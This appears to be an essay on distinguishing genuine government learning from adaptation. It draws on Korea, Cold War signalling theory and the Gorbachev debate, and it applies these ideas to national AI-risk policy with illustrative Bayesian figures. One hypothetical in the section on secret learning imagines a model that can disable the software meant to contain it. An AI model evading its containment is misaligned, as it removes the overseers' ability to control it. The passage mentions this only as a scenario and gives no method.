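Truman's decision to fight in Korea is a test case for separating a sincere lesson from a convenient one. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder explains American policy in the early Cold War largely by coalition politics. One group in Washington wanted to concentrate on Europe, another cared more about Asia, and a doctrine of resisting communism everywhere gave each something it wanted. On this view, Truman's references to Munich helped win support for a policy that the coalition already needed.

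Levy disagrees, relying on historical work by Ernest May and Robert Jervis, and there is good evidence for his view. Truman recalled in his memoirs that, as he flew back to Washington after the North Korean attack in June 1950, he thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where aggressors had gone unpunished in the 1930s. Truman had a decision to defend when he wrote this, so the earlier American plans are stronger evidence. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left the country outside the line that American forces would automatically defend. If American officials saw little strategic value in South Korea in January, a belief about unpunished aggression helps to explain why they went to war there in June.

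Snyder's supporters could answer that the situation had changed. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Communists had won in China, and Truman's opponents were accusing him of losing China. A president with no opinion about Munich might have fought in Korea under the same pressure. There is therefore stronger evidence that Truman believed the lesson of Munich than that it caused him to fight.

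Both explanations can also be true at once, because a leader can believe a lesson and find it useful. Truman could use Munich to persuade Congress and the public only if many of them had already drawn the same lesson from the 1930s, and those people would have learned even if he had been completely cynical.

### What better research would look like

Levy asks researchers to specify who learned, what they learned and from which experience. The claim that "America learned from Vietnam" is too vague to test. Two officials could both have learned from Vietnam and still disagree about the next war. Levy suspects that Americans learned more from the war about how to fight and the need for support at home than about when to intervene.

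Levy recommends comparing people who face the same situation but have had different experiences or hold different positions. Researchers might compare politicians in office with those out of office, or ministries responsible for a region with those responsible for a subject such as trade. If officials under the same pressures want different policies, and the differences match their past experiences, the pressures alone cannot explain what they want.

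Dan Reiter's study of alliances applies this idea to small countries. Belgium tried neutrality before both world wars and Germany invaded it both times, so it joined NATO in 1949. Sweden escaped both wars as a neutral country and stayed neutral after 1945. Across many such cases, Reiter found that a country's wartime experience predicted its choice much better than the level of threat it faced. This is strong evidence against structural adjustment, because a government that was adjusting would be responding to the threat. But Sweden's geography didn't change, and it may explain both why the country escaped the wars and why it kept choosing neutrality.

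Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how individual American officials reasoned from Munich, Korea and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argued that the memory of Korea helps to explain why they sent ground troops but ruled out harsher options, since China had entered the Korean War when American forces pushed north. Levy suggests extending the study to the following years and asking whether theories of learning can predict which officials first gave up on a military solution. Those officials all saw the same bad news, so the order in which they changed their minds would be informative.

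Researchers have also looked for learning in large sets of cases. Russell Leng followed pairs of states through successive crises and found that a state that did badly in one crisis tended to bargain more coercively in the next. That looks like learning, but Leng measured behaviour, and a government might also bargain harder because it had rearmed or its voters were angry. Levy therefore suggests measuring beliefs more directly, for instance by analysing statements and documents over time, as Zeev Maoz and Allison Astorino did for Egypt and Israel between 1970 and 1978. He also recommends process tracing, following a decision step by step to see whether the new belief led to it.

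### Later replies

Andrew Bennett's work on Soviet interventions comes close to what Levy asked for. Levy had already taken an idea from Bennett's 1990 dissertation and refined it into structural adjustment. In *Condemned to Repetition?* (1999), Bennett used interviews, Politburo documents and public statements to establish what Soviet and Russian officials believed, and he tested learning against rival explanations. He began by asking why Moscow used more force in distant Angola in 1975 than it did to save its own empire between 1989 and 1991, when it had far more at stake.

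In Bennett's account, Soviet leaders in the 1970s learned from apparent successes in Vietnam and elsewhere that intervention worked, and later learned from Afghanistan that it did not. That lesson did not last beyond the Soviet collapse, when Russian leaders feared that Russia itself would break up, and in 1994 they invaded Chechnya. These changes in policy count against a simple explanation from interests, but less against one from economic decline, which made force harder to afford in 1989 than in 1975. Bennett's case is strongest where officials with different experience of intervention wanted different policies at the same time, because they all faced the same economy.

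In *The importance of international learning* (2003), Jeffrey Knopf objected that scholars had mostly treated learning as something that happens within one country's foreign policy. People care about learning partly because they hope it will reduce war, and one state's learning will often not be enough to do that. Knopf wanted research on what two or more states learn together.

The history of missile defence shows why it matters that Levy's cycle has no step for one government persuading another. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences against missiles would only make both countries build more missiles. Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. As long as only the Americans held McNamara's view, acting on it would have left their cities open to attack while the Soviet Union protected its own. By 1972 both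 governments had signed a treaty limiting such defences. Levy's cycle could describe how the belief spread within the US government, but not how the Soviet government might have been persuaded. His alternatives to learning remain relevant, however, since the Soviet Union may have signed because it feared that American defences would turn out better than its own.

In his later writing on nuclear weapons, Knopf is less strict about definitions. He thinks no concept of learning is best for every purpose, and that a scholar who wants to reduce the risk of nuclear war has good reason to study learning that rivals share. This is compatible with Levy's view, because one can define learning without requiring accuracy and then ask separately whether two rivals have learned the same thing.

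The subtitle of Zaki's 2026 article on policy learning borrows Levy's minefield metaphor. Zaki tries to bring order to the field by sorting its many terms into forms, modes, mechanisms and types of learning. He also separates whether learning occurs from what it produces. For Zaki, learning occurs when policy actors deliberately seek and process knowledge relevant to policy, and the outcome can range from no change to a great deal of change.

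Zaki and Levy would therefore disagree about some cases. If a health ministry thoroughly reviews its vaccine policy and ends up exactly as confident in it as before, it has learned by Zaki's definition, because it deliberately sought information, but not by Levy's, because no belief, confidence or skill changed. A president who is shocked into a new belief by an attack has learned by Levy's definition but not by Zaki's, because the president did not deliberately seek information. Zaki's definition is easier to apply, since outsiders can often see whether a government commissioned a review. But governments also commission reviews to delay or support a decision, so a review cannot show that anybody wanted to know the answer.

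More than twenty years after Levy wrote, *Learning in Political Analysis* still found no established standard for telling learning from mimicry, in which one government copies another without asking whether the policy works. Researchers who study how policies spread have measured learning in very different ways. Some checked whether governments copied reforms that had changed health spending elsewhere, which at least concerns results. Others measured the share of a state's population already living under a policy such as a smoking ban, but that share would rise just as fast if every town were adopting the policy because it was popular.

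### When a government concludes that the danger is small

Levy does not require learning to be accurate. This is awkward for people who worry about AI, because they cannot judge whether a government has learned by whether it agrees with them. Suppose ministers in one country feared that chatbots would help amateurs make biological weapons. They paid for careful trials, in which volunteers with a chatbot did no better than volunteers with only a search engine. If the ministers worried less afterwards, they had learned. Suppose ministers in another country have always feared AI and say so every year. They may be right, but their speeches are not evidence that they have learned anything.

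The same goes for Trump's "hoax" remark. Someone who thinks the remark foolish cannot conclude from it that the president has failed to learn. One would have to know what he believed about the danger earlier and whether some experience changed that belief. A reassuring conclusion needs the same scrutiny as an alarming one. If the ministers who paid for the trials had dropped their planned rules a week before the results came in, the results could not have persuaded them.

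## What kinds of evidence can tell learning from adaptation

The order of events was enough to tell learning from adaptation in the case of the ministers who dropped their rules before the trial results came in. Evidence about governments is rarely so clear. A government that has learned about AI risk could give a speech or set up a new office, but so could one that has only adapted, so an observer has to judge how likely each kind of government would be to do so.

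Evidence helps show whether a government has learned only if it is more or less likely under learning than under the rival explanations. If every government makes speeches about safe AI, a speech by one of them is no reason to think it has changed its mind, even if a government that had changed its mind would make the same speech.

### Weighing one piece of evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an observer's estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. An observer who sees a 30 per cent chance that a government has learned puts the odds at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then:

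odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the government has learned, divided by the chance of seeing it if the government has not. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often either kind of government produces such evidence.

Suppose the government opens an agency for AI safety. The chance of this might be 90 per cent if it has learned, but 70 per cent even if it has not, because an agency is cheap and gives ministers something to announce. The ratio is 90 divided by 70, or about 1.3, which raises the odds that the government has learned from 0.43 to 0.55. The probability therefore rises from about 30 per cent to about 36 per cent.

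Suppose instead that the government gives up something valuable. It has an AI system that could run air traffic control with fewer delays than the present one, but it declines to use the system and says that controllers could not correct it if it went wrong. The chance of such a refusal might be 50 per cent if the government has learned and 10 per cent if it has not. The refusal is then five times as likely from a government that has learned, which raises the probability that this one has learned from 30 to about 68 per cent. A government that has learned is less likely to give up the system than to open an agency, but giving up the system is much better evidence of learning because a government that has not learned would rarely do it.

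In a hypothetical group of 1,000 governments, 300 have learned. Of those 300, 270 open an agency, but so do 490 of the other 700, so only 270 of the 760 governments with an agency have learned. By contrast, 150 of the 300 that have learned give up the air traffic system, and only 70 of the other 700 do, so 150 of the 220 that give it up have learned.

The starting figure of 30 per cent is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. An observer who began at 5 per cent would reach only 21 per cent after seeing the government give up the system.

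Evidence that seems to fit learning can count against it. A government whose companies are behind might propose that every country stop training larger models. Say 40 per cent of such governments would propose this if they had learned about the danger, and 60 per cent of those that had not learned would propose it to catch up. If the probability that the government had learned was 30 per cent before the proposal, it is about 22 per cent afterwards.

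### Two indicators at once

If the government opens the agency and also gives up the air traffic system, the observer can multiply the two ratios, provided the two acts are independent. The probability that the government has learned then rises to about 73 per cent. In the imaginary group, 184 governments do both, and 135 of them have learned.

The acts are independent in this sense if, among governments that have learned, those that give up the system are as likely as the rest to have an agency, and the same is true among governments that have not learned. Often the acts are not independent. For example, an ally might sell its best chips only to countries that have a safety agency and keep AI out of air traffic control, so a government that wanted the chips would do both to get them. If every government that gives up the system also has an agency, 150 governments that have learned do both,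 as do 70 that have not. The probability that a government that does both has learned is therefore 68 per cent, the same as if we knew only that it had given up the system.

Dependence between two indicators can also make them stronger evidence together. Governments that have not learned might open an agency to avoid giving anything up. If only 20 of them, instead of 49, both opened an agency and gave something up, a government that did both would have about an 87 per cent probability of having learned.

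Speeches are especially easy to count more than once. If ten ministers read out lines that the same office wrote, their speeches amount to one piece of evidence about what the government believes. They may also show how well the office can enforce a message.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Scholars who trace a decision step by step classify evidence by how finding it, or failing to find it, would affect an explanation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing does little to confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it only slightly. The tests differ in degree, although their names suggest certainty.

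The existence of an AI agency is a weak hoop test, since it barely supports the claim that a government has learned, but its absence weakens that claim a good deal. A smoking gun would be, for example, a secret memo in which a minister tells colleagues that an accident changed his mind about AI. Outsiders rarely see such memos, so not finding one is almost no evidence against learning.

| What the observer looks for | Chance if the government has learned | Chance if it has not | Probability of learning if found | Probability of learning if not found |
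|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI safety agency | 90% | 70% | 36% | 12.5% |
| The air traffic system given up | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| A secret memo about a change of mind | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |

*Illustrative figures, starting from a probability of 30 per cent.*

Scholars also describe straws in the wind, which support or weaken an explanation only slightly, and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and eliminate the others. Doubly decisive tests are rare, but weak evidence can accumulate. Five pieces of evidence as weak as the agency would raise the probability to about 60 per cent if they were independent.

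The memo is strong evidence of learning only if governments do not write such memos for outsiders to find. Finding one would raise the probability of learning to 81 per cent if one in a hundred governments that had not learned leaked a convincing fake, but only to 46 per cent if five in a hundred did.

### Signals, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Governments use signals to tell others what they intend, and an insincere government can often send the same signal as a sincere one. Indices are evidence about future behaviour that is too hard to fake or, as *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* puts it, too integral to the actor's make-up. For example, a job applicant's claim to speak Polish is a signal, but a phone call in Polish that the employer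 overhears is an index.

Jervis also studied how governments manipulate indices. A count of a government's safety researchers is useful partly because nobody has a reason to distort it until the government learns that foreigners are counting. The government can then give the title "safety researcher" to people who do other work.

A costly signal is an act that a government would find too expensive unless it meant it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make signals costly. They can sink costs by spending money up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

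Tying hands works only if somebody is willing to punish leaders for going back on their word. Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that domestic audiences seldom do. Citizens care about their country's reputation whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat, and authoritarian governments do not see the risk to a democratic leader in the way the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard studied threats in crises, and promises about AI may work differently. But if they are right, Beijing would have little reason to trust an American promise just because the president would be embarrassed to break it.

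In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of cost. A government pays instalment costs over the following years. By Quek's figures, keeping about twenty American nuclear warheads at a base in Europe costs roughly $260 million a year, and each year the United States could decide to stop. A government pays reducible costs up front but can recover them if it keeps its promise. For example, it might build a large laboratory for testing AI models that would pay for itself in fees only if the government made testing compulsory.

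In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal became more credible when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than a free one. A small safety budget may therefore do little to convince a rival. Even a real sacrifice may sway a rival less than the government making it expects. *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016), which reports earlier experiments, found that people randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but the recipients of their signals did not give way as the senders expected.

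In 2023 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four mechanisms to AI. Its examples of tied hands include policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. It lists licensing requirements and large investments in test facilities as sunk costs. The facilities fit that description better. A later government can repeal a licensing law, so licensing seems closer to an instalment cost, and companies bear much of it.

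### Costs and reasons

Even a large sacrifice shows only that a government is committed to something. Fearon's theory covers how one state convinces another of what it wants, but doesn't address how the state came to want it. Martin (2010) observes in *International Institutions* that scholars often confused commitment with signalling until Fearon separated them. A binding treaty may restrain a government for decades without showing whether anyone in that government thinks AI is dangerous.

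To see the problem in the air traffic example, suppose that of the 700 governments that have not learned, 350 are using the language of safety as cover and 350 are adjusting to incentives, such as an ally's terms for selling chips. Perhaps 2 per cent of the first group (7 governments) and 18 per cent of the second (63) would give up the system. Of the 220 governments that give it up in all, about 3 per cent are using cover and 29 per cent are adjusting. The sacrifice therefore almost rules out cover, but the chance of structural adjustment stays close to its starting value of 35 per cent.

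Giving up something valuable also doesn't show that a government's belief is new, since a government that has always feared AI would give up the air traffic system just as readily. To show learning, an observer needs evidence of change over time, such as a record that the same ministers approved a similar system two years earlier.

### What to expect under each reading

An observer can also check when the change came, what officials said in private, which parts of the government changed and how long the change lasted. Each of Levy's main alternative explanations to learning would leave a somewhat different pattern.

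| Reading | Timing | Private records | Spread across agencies | Cost | After incentives or leaders change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Just before a summit, vote or inquiry | Talk about presentation, with the old view of the danger intact | New words in press and diplomatic offices, old work elsewhere | Low | Fades when the audience loses interest |
| Structural adjustment | Soon after a shift in power, money or technology | The old reasoning with new figures | As far as the new incentive reaches | Sometimes high, if it pays | Ends with the incentive, but may survive a new leader |
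| Turnover | Soon after new people take office | Newcomers held the view before they arrived | From the top down, often against resistance | Whatever the newcomers will accept | May survive new incentives, but is at risk when the newcomers leave |
| Simple learning | After a test, accident or failure that discredits a method | Officials explain why the old method failed and keep the goal | From the unit that had the experience to others doing similar work | The price of a better method | Lasts while the goal does, if officials write it into routines |
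| Complex learning | After experience shows that goals conflict, often with a delay | Officials argue over which goal should give way | Ministries with different goals all revise their plans | High, because the government gives up something it still values | Survives new incentives, and new leaders if the organisation has learned |

Simple learning and structural adjustment are the hardest to tell apart from outside the government, as with Pakistan's missile plans. New technology can simultaneously change a government's incentives and show that its old methods have failed. Private records are the best way to distinguish the two, but governments often keep these records closed for decades, and a rival deciding whether to sign an agreement cannot wait that long.

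A change that spreads across agencies is useful evidence of learning mainly when nobody ordered it. A president can quickly make every department adopt the same statement about AI. But if the energy ministry and the armed forces have different interests and separately start to refuse AI systems they cannot correct, adaptation to a single incentive becomes a less likely explanation.

Another test is to wait until the incentive disappears. If restraint continues after a shortage of chips ends, the shortage alone no longer explains it. But a policy that survives can also make a government seem to have learned more than it has. Organisations keep paying for offices and following rules after everybody has forgotten the reason for them, and an agency whose staff want to keep their jobs may continue after people stop believing in the danger.

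### When learning leaves little trace

Governments can learn a lot in secret. Suppose officials test a new model and find that it can disable the software meant to contain it. They might lose all confidence in their safeguards and still say nothing, since a public warning could help attackers or show a rival how advanced the country's research is. Outsiders would hear the same speeches as before. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that a government hasn't learned if it does most of its testing in secret than if it usually publishes its results.

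A sincere government may also be too weak to act, as Andropov thought he was over Afghanistan. A prime minister whose country imports its AI cannot stop a foreign company from releasing a model abroad, and at home may depend on a coalition partner that opposes any new rules.

A government's strength affects the likelihood ratio itself. If only one in ten governments that had learned were strong enough to give up the air traffic system, they would as a group be no more likely to do it than governments that had not learned. Whether a government gave it up would then be no evidence either way. For a weak government, it makes more sense to look at acts within its power, such as what it asks for in private talks or whom it hires.

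### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Governments do not judge one another the way Bayes' rule recommends. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials to learn which indicators people used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She studied British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the views of the Soviet Union held by the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration.

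Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary. In the first, they rely on costly behaviour, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or signing an arms control treaty. In the second, they look mainly at changes in the adversary's military strength. In the third, which was her own, leaders notice what is vivid or fits their expectations and theories, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. The evidence favoured her explanation in all three cases, although costly behaviour did change some leaders' minds.

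Both Soviet acts that required real sacrifice and vivid personal impressions played a part in Reagan's change of mind. Until mid-1987 he thought the Soviet Union wanted to expand. He was impressed when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on medium-range missiles, and more so when Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in 1988 and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and independent courts. But Reagan also kept citing his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits he took it as a sign of good faith, though granting a few permits required very little sacrifice from Moscow.

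Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, followed the same events and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. A sceptic who accepted that these acts were informative would have become at least a little less sure, but Weinberger in effect gave them a likelihood ratio of one. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, was just as unmoved by evidence of hostility, and still saw the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

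Neville Chamberlain also trusted his personal impressions and relied partly on what Hitler told him in private. Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not ask whether the leaders judged correctly, but most historians would agree that Chamberlain's impressions misled him and that Reagan's served him fairly well. Her study therefore shows that face-to-face meetings persuade leaders, but it gives no reason to think that leaders can tell sincerity from acting.

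The intelligence agencies mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict how many weapons Moscow would build, then treated the predicted weapons as evidence of those intentions.

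If the pattern holds for AI, American analysts would judge China's intentions largely from its chips, data centres and models, while the president relied on conversations with Xi Jinping. Neither source is good evidence of whether Beijing has learned about AI risk. A government might build more data centres because it has dismissed the danger, or because it fears it and believes a rival would handle it worse.

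All of Yarhi-Milo's observers worked for Western democracies, because other governments have not opened enough of their records. Her findings may help predict how Washington or London would interpret a change in Chinese policy, but they are a much weaker guide to how Beijing would interpret a change in American or British policy.

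## The disputed case of Gorbachev's foreign policy

Historians still disagree about whether Mikhail Gorbachev came to believe something new about security or only adjusted to his country's decline, even after reading Politburo notes, interviewing Soviet marshals and comparing dozens of memoirs. Reagan had to judge him at the time from summits, treaties and troop movements.

### What changed between 1985 and 1990

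When Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985, Soviet leaders believed the country had to match American nuclear forces, whatever it took. In January 1986 he proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000, and he soon called for "new thinking". By this he meant that no country could be secure in the nuclear age while its rivals felt threatened, and that the interests of all humanity came before class struggle.

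In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Moscow also gave up the Oka, a new missile that had flown only 450 kilometres in tests and so fell outside the talks.

A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops, whether or not the West did the same. The last Soviet soldiers left Afghanistan in February 1989. When the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell later that year, Moscow did not send troops to save them, and in 1990 it accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Concessions on this scale make it unlikely that Gorbachev was using disarmament only as cover, although a secret Soviet biological weapons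 programme continued throughout these years.

### The case for learning

Stein (1994), in *Political learning by doing*, argues that explaining the direction of Soviet policy requires knowing how Gorbachev understood the problem of security, because neither the balance of power nor the arrival of a younger generation can explain it. In her account he was an "uncommitted thinker" with few fixed views on security, and he was eager to learn because he wanted to reform the country at home. The problem was also "ill-structured", meaning roughly that people agreed neither on a solution nor on what one would look like. So he tried something, quickly saw how it failed, and revised his understanding of the problem.

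The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, gives details that fit this account. Earlier Soviet leaders knew their missile programmes well, but Gorbachev had run the party in a farming region and first dealt with nuclear weapons only a few years before he took power. In 1987 he was still asking whether anyone could turn back a missile after launch. During a simulated attack he refused to order a counterstrike, even for training.

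He also consulted widely. On New Year's Eve 1985 he met all the Soviet arms negotiators, asked them for new ideas and had them repeat those ideas to the whole Politburo. He brought in the physicists Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeyev, along with Georgy Arbatov, who ran the institute that studied the United States. Foreign leaders influenced him too. In July 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, told him that Reagan had common sense and that American politics could change.

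The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 shows the trial and error that Stein describes. Gorbachev offered a single package that covered medium-range missiles, halved long-range ones and limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile defence. Reagan would not give up testing SDI in space, and the summit ended without an agreement. A few months later Gorbachev took the medium-range missiles out of the package, and he had a treaty on them by the end of 1987. This change only improved his method, so it counts as simple learning. But he had also stopped insisting that Soviet forces match those of all their opponents together, and had left British and French weapons out of the count without consulting his generals. His predecessors had treated parity almost as a goal in itself, so ranking reform above it comes closer to complex learning.

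It is harder to say when Gorbachev's beliefs changed. Zubok distinguishes two phases. At first he and his circle wanted disarmament mainly to improve relations with the West and free themselves for reform at home. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they came to see disarmament as a moral duty and as part of remaking the world order. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later said that Chernobyl "tore the blindfold from our eyes".

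Gorbachev had already proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before Chernobyl. According to Zubok, the plan came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko, who both believed in strict parity. They could support disarmament because they thought the United States needed nuclear weapons for its global aims and the Soviet Union did not. The plan served their old goals, so for them it was tactical adaptation. Gorbachev then made the same plan central to new thinking.

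Gorbachev's speeches do not show when he changed his mind either. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger classified him as a traditionalist until March 1985 and an ardent reformer afterwards, which would mean he changed his mind in the month he gained power. Stein rejects the earlier speeches as evidence of his thinking because Soviet politicians could not speak freely until they reached the top. She is probably right, but without those speeches there is little record of what he believed before he is supposed to have learned. Stein interviewed him in 1993, but by then he had good reason to remember himself as open-minded.

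Some scholars go further and argue that learning by Soviet leaders was the underlying cause of the Cold War's end. On this view, which Lebow sets out, the Cold War was a conflict of ideologies and could end only when one side gave up its ideology. But a government might also give up an ideology because it has become too expensive.

### The case for adjustment to decline

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) begins with the expense. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and it halved between 1975 and 1980. Over the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. Britain's growth had lagged Germany's by slightly less than that before the First World War, and Britain responded by reducing its commitments and seeking better relations with its rivals.

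The Soviet Union was also trying to compete with a much richer country. Even by a generous CIA estimate, its economy was never more than 57 per cent the size of America's. In the early 1980s defence took roughly 40 per cent of the state budget and 15 to 20 per cent of GDP, at least four times the American level. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were also rising. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers, while American factories made more than 8.6 million. Soviet officers feared the weapons that such electronics would make possible.

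Brooks and Wohlforth describe a change in the world economy that earlier writers had mostly missed. In the 1980s Western companies were spreading production across borders and sharing the cost of new technology, and the Soviet bloc had almost no part in this. The West also restricted what it sold to Moscow, and would relax those restrictions only if Soviet foreign policy became less threatening. This helps explain why Gorbachev opened the economy to foreign investors in 1987 as well as reducing Soviet commitments abroad. In December of that year Akhromeyev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that the Soviet Union had made "such a lopsided deal on INF" because it could not stay isolated.

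Much of this is structural adjustment in Levy's terms, and it had started before Gorbachev, so the restraint of 1989 was less of a break than it seemed. Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko held down the growth of military spending. The leadership ruled out invading Poland in 1980 and 1981, and Andropov reportedly said that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted".

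At first Gorbachev planned to raise military spending, tried to end the Afghan war by escalating it and sent more arms to clients in poorer countries, expecting faster growth to pay for it all. The faster growth did not come, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. The government's internal debt rose from 22 per cent of GDP in 1987 to 36 per cent in 1988. Brooks and Wohlforth find that he began to rely on the more radical new thinkers only then.

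Brooks and Wohlforth do not deny that Soviet leaders changed their minds, but they call the new ideas largely endogenous, meaning that they had their effect mainly because of the economic decline behind them. Learning can also be endogenous in this sense. Vadim Medvedev, a Politburo member, recalled that only under acute economic pressure "did the scales fall from our eyes". Brooks and Wohlforth quote him as evidence of the pressure, but he is also describing people who drew a new conclusion from experience, which is how Levy defines learning. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to the claim that ideas changed Soviet policy independently of the economy, but a weaker one to the claim that Soviet leaders learned.

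### English's reply

*Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (English 2002) criticises Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material explanations over the influence of Gorbachev and the other new thinkers. English accepts that the economy was in serious decline and the empire overextended. But he thinks that most of the old leadership would have muddled on indefinitely, and that the new thinkers acted from ideals as well as from need. In his view, they had no better argument than economic necessity for winning over conservatives in the Politburo.

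English also holds that Gorbachev had intended radical change all along. If so, English's argument partly counts against Stein's, because a leader who takes office with his beliefs already formed did not learn them there. The new thinkers might have learned over the preceding decades, in which case Soviet policy changed in 1985 because new leaders took over. Scholars who agree that ideas mattered can therefore disagree about whether the government learned anything after Gorbachev took charge.

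In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) reply that English attacks a claim they never made, that decline left Moscow no choice. They claim only that retrenchment, meaning cuts to commitments and forces, was the most likely response. They also object that English never says how likely the alternatives were.

Brooks and Wohlforth also give no figure for how likely a declining Soviet Union was to retrench if its leaders had learned nothing. The strength of retrenchment as evidence of learning depends on that figure. Suppose the chance of retrenchment was 80 per cent without learning and 90 per cent with it. Retrenchment would then be very weak evidence of learning. If the chance without learning were 30 per cent, retrenchment would be three times as likely with learning as without it. Historians have only one Soviet Union to study, so they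 cannot measure either probability, and much of the dispute is about how to guess them.

### Ideas that needed a patron

Many of the ideas were older than Gorbachev's rule. Political analysts in Moscow were writing about new thinking in the nuclear age by 1982 and 1983, according to Zubok, and Georgy Shakhnazarov, a Central Committee official, defended in print the idea that countries could be secure only together. These writings hardly changed Soviet policy.

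Sarah Mendelson, in her work on the withdrawal from Afghanistan, argues that specialists had advised against the war for years, but their advice mattered only after Gorbachev and his allies had gained control of appointments and institutions and could put it on the political agenda. Jeffrey Checkel reached a similar conclusion in *World Politics*. Soviet specialists developed a new view of international affairs that shaped Gorbachev's thinking, but in the early years its influence depended on individuals who promoted it and on moments when leaders were looking for a new policy. Those moments depended partly on the country's situation abroad, so Checkel's account allows a considerable role for the pressures that Brooks and Wohlforth describe.

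These accounts complicate the case that Gorbachev learned, since the specialists did not need to change their minds. They gained a patron, much as advisers in Farkas's model gain influence when events support their views. Gorbachev may have learned from them, or he may have promoted people who already agreed with him. His handling of Afghanistan suggests he learned something, because he tried escalation before he chose to leave. Andropov had reached the same conclusion about the war, but Arbatov told Stein that Andropov's review had not covered the fundamentals of Soviet security.

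### Dates and private records

The troop cut of December 1988 fits the economic account well. The deficit was growing fast, and soldiers were expensive to maintain. The Politburo discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence to prevent domestic criticism of the cut. Gorbachev refused, because people who saw the figure would think the cut absurdly small.

The missile treaty fits the economic explanation less well, because Gorbachev had made most of the important concessions by the spring of 1987, before the worst of the budget crisis, and scrapping missiles the country had already built saved little money. Zubok dates serious budgetary pressure to the end of 1988 and thinks the reform agenda mattered far more. Brooks and Wohlforth could answer that Gorbachev was looking ahead. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another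 round of the arms race because it was "already at the limit of our capabilities".

That remark comes from the record of a closed meeting, but Gorbachev may still have tailored it to the colleagues who were there. If English is right that economic arguments worked best on conservatives, he had reason to use them whatever he believed. After the summit he assured the same colleagues that defence allocations would stay as they were and that pacifism must not spread in the army. Those statements don't sound like a leader who was desperate to save money or had lost faith in force. He may have meant them, or he may have been keeping the generals calm.

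Outsiders could also be wrong about what was new. The Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war, but when Gorbachev and Reagan signed the 1985 declaration on the subject, one of Reagan's advisers took it for a major Soviet reversal.

### The same decline, other conclusions

If decline alone explains the new policy, conservatives who saw the same figures should have reached roughly the same conclusions. Brooks and Wohlforth find that many did. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who as defence minister joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, said in 1999 that the country had lacked the power to keep opposing the West. Igor Belousov, the head of the Military-Industrial Commission, said that the Soviet Union needed a treaty on long-range weapons "like we need bread and water". Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, was one of the few to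 object. He told Gorbachev that defence took less than 12 per cent of output, but he persuaded hardly anybody and later conceded that the share might have been 15 per cent.

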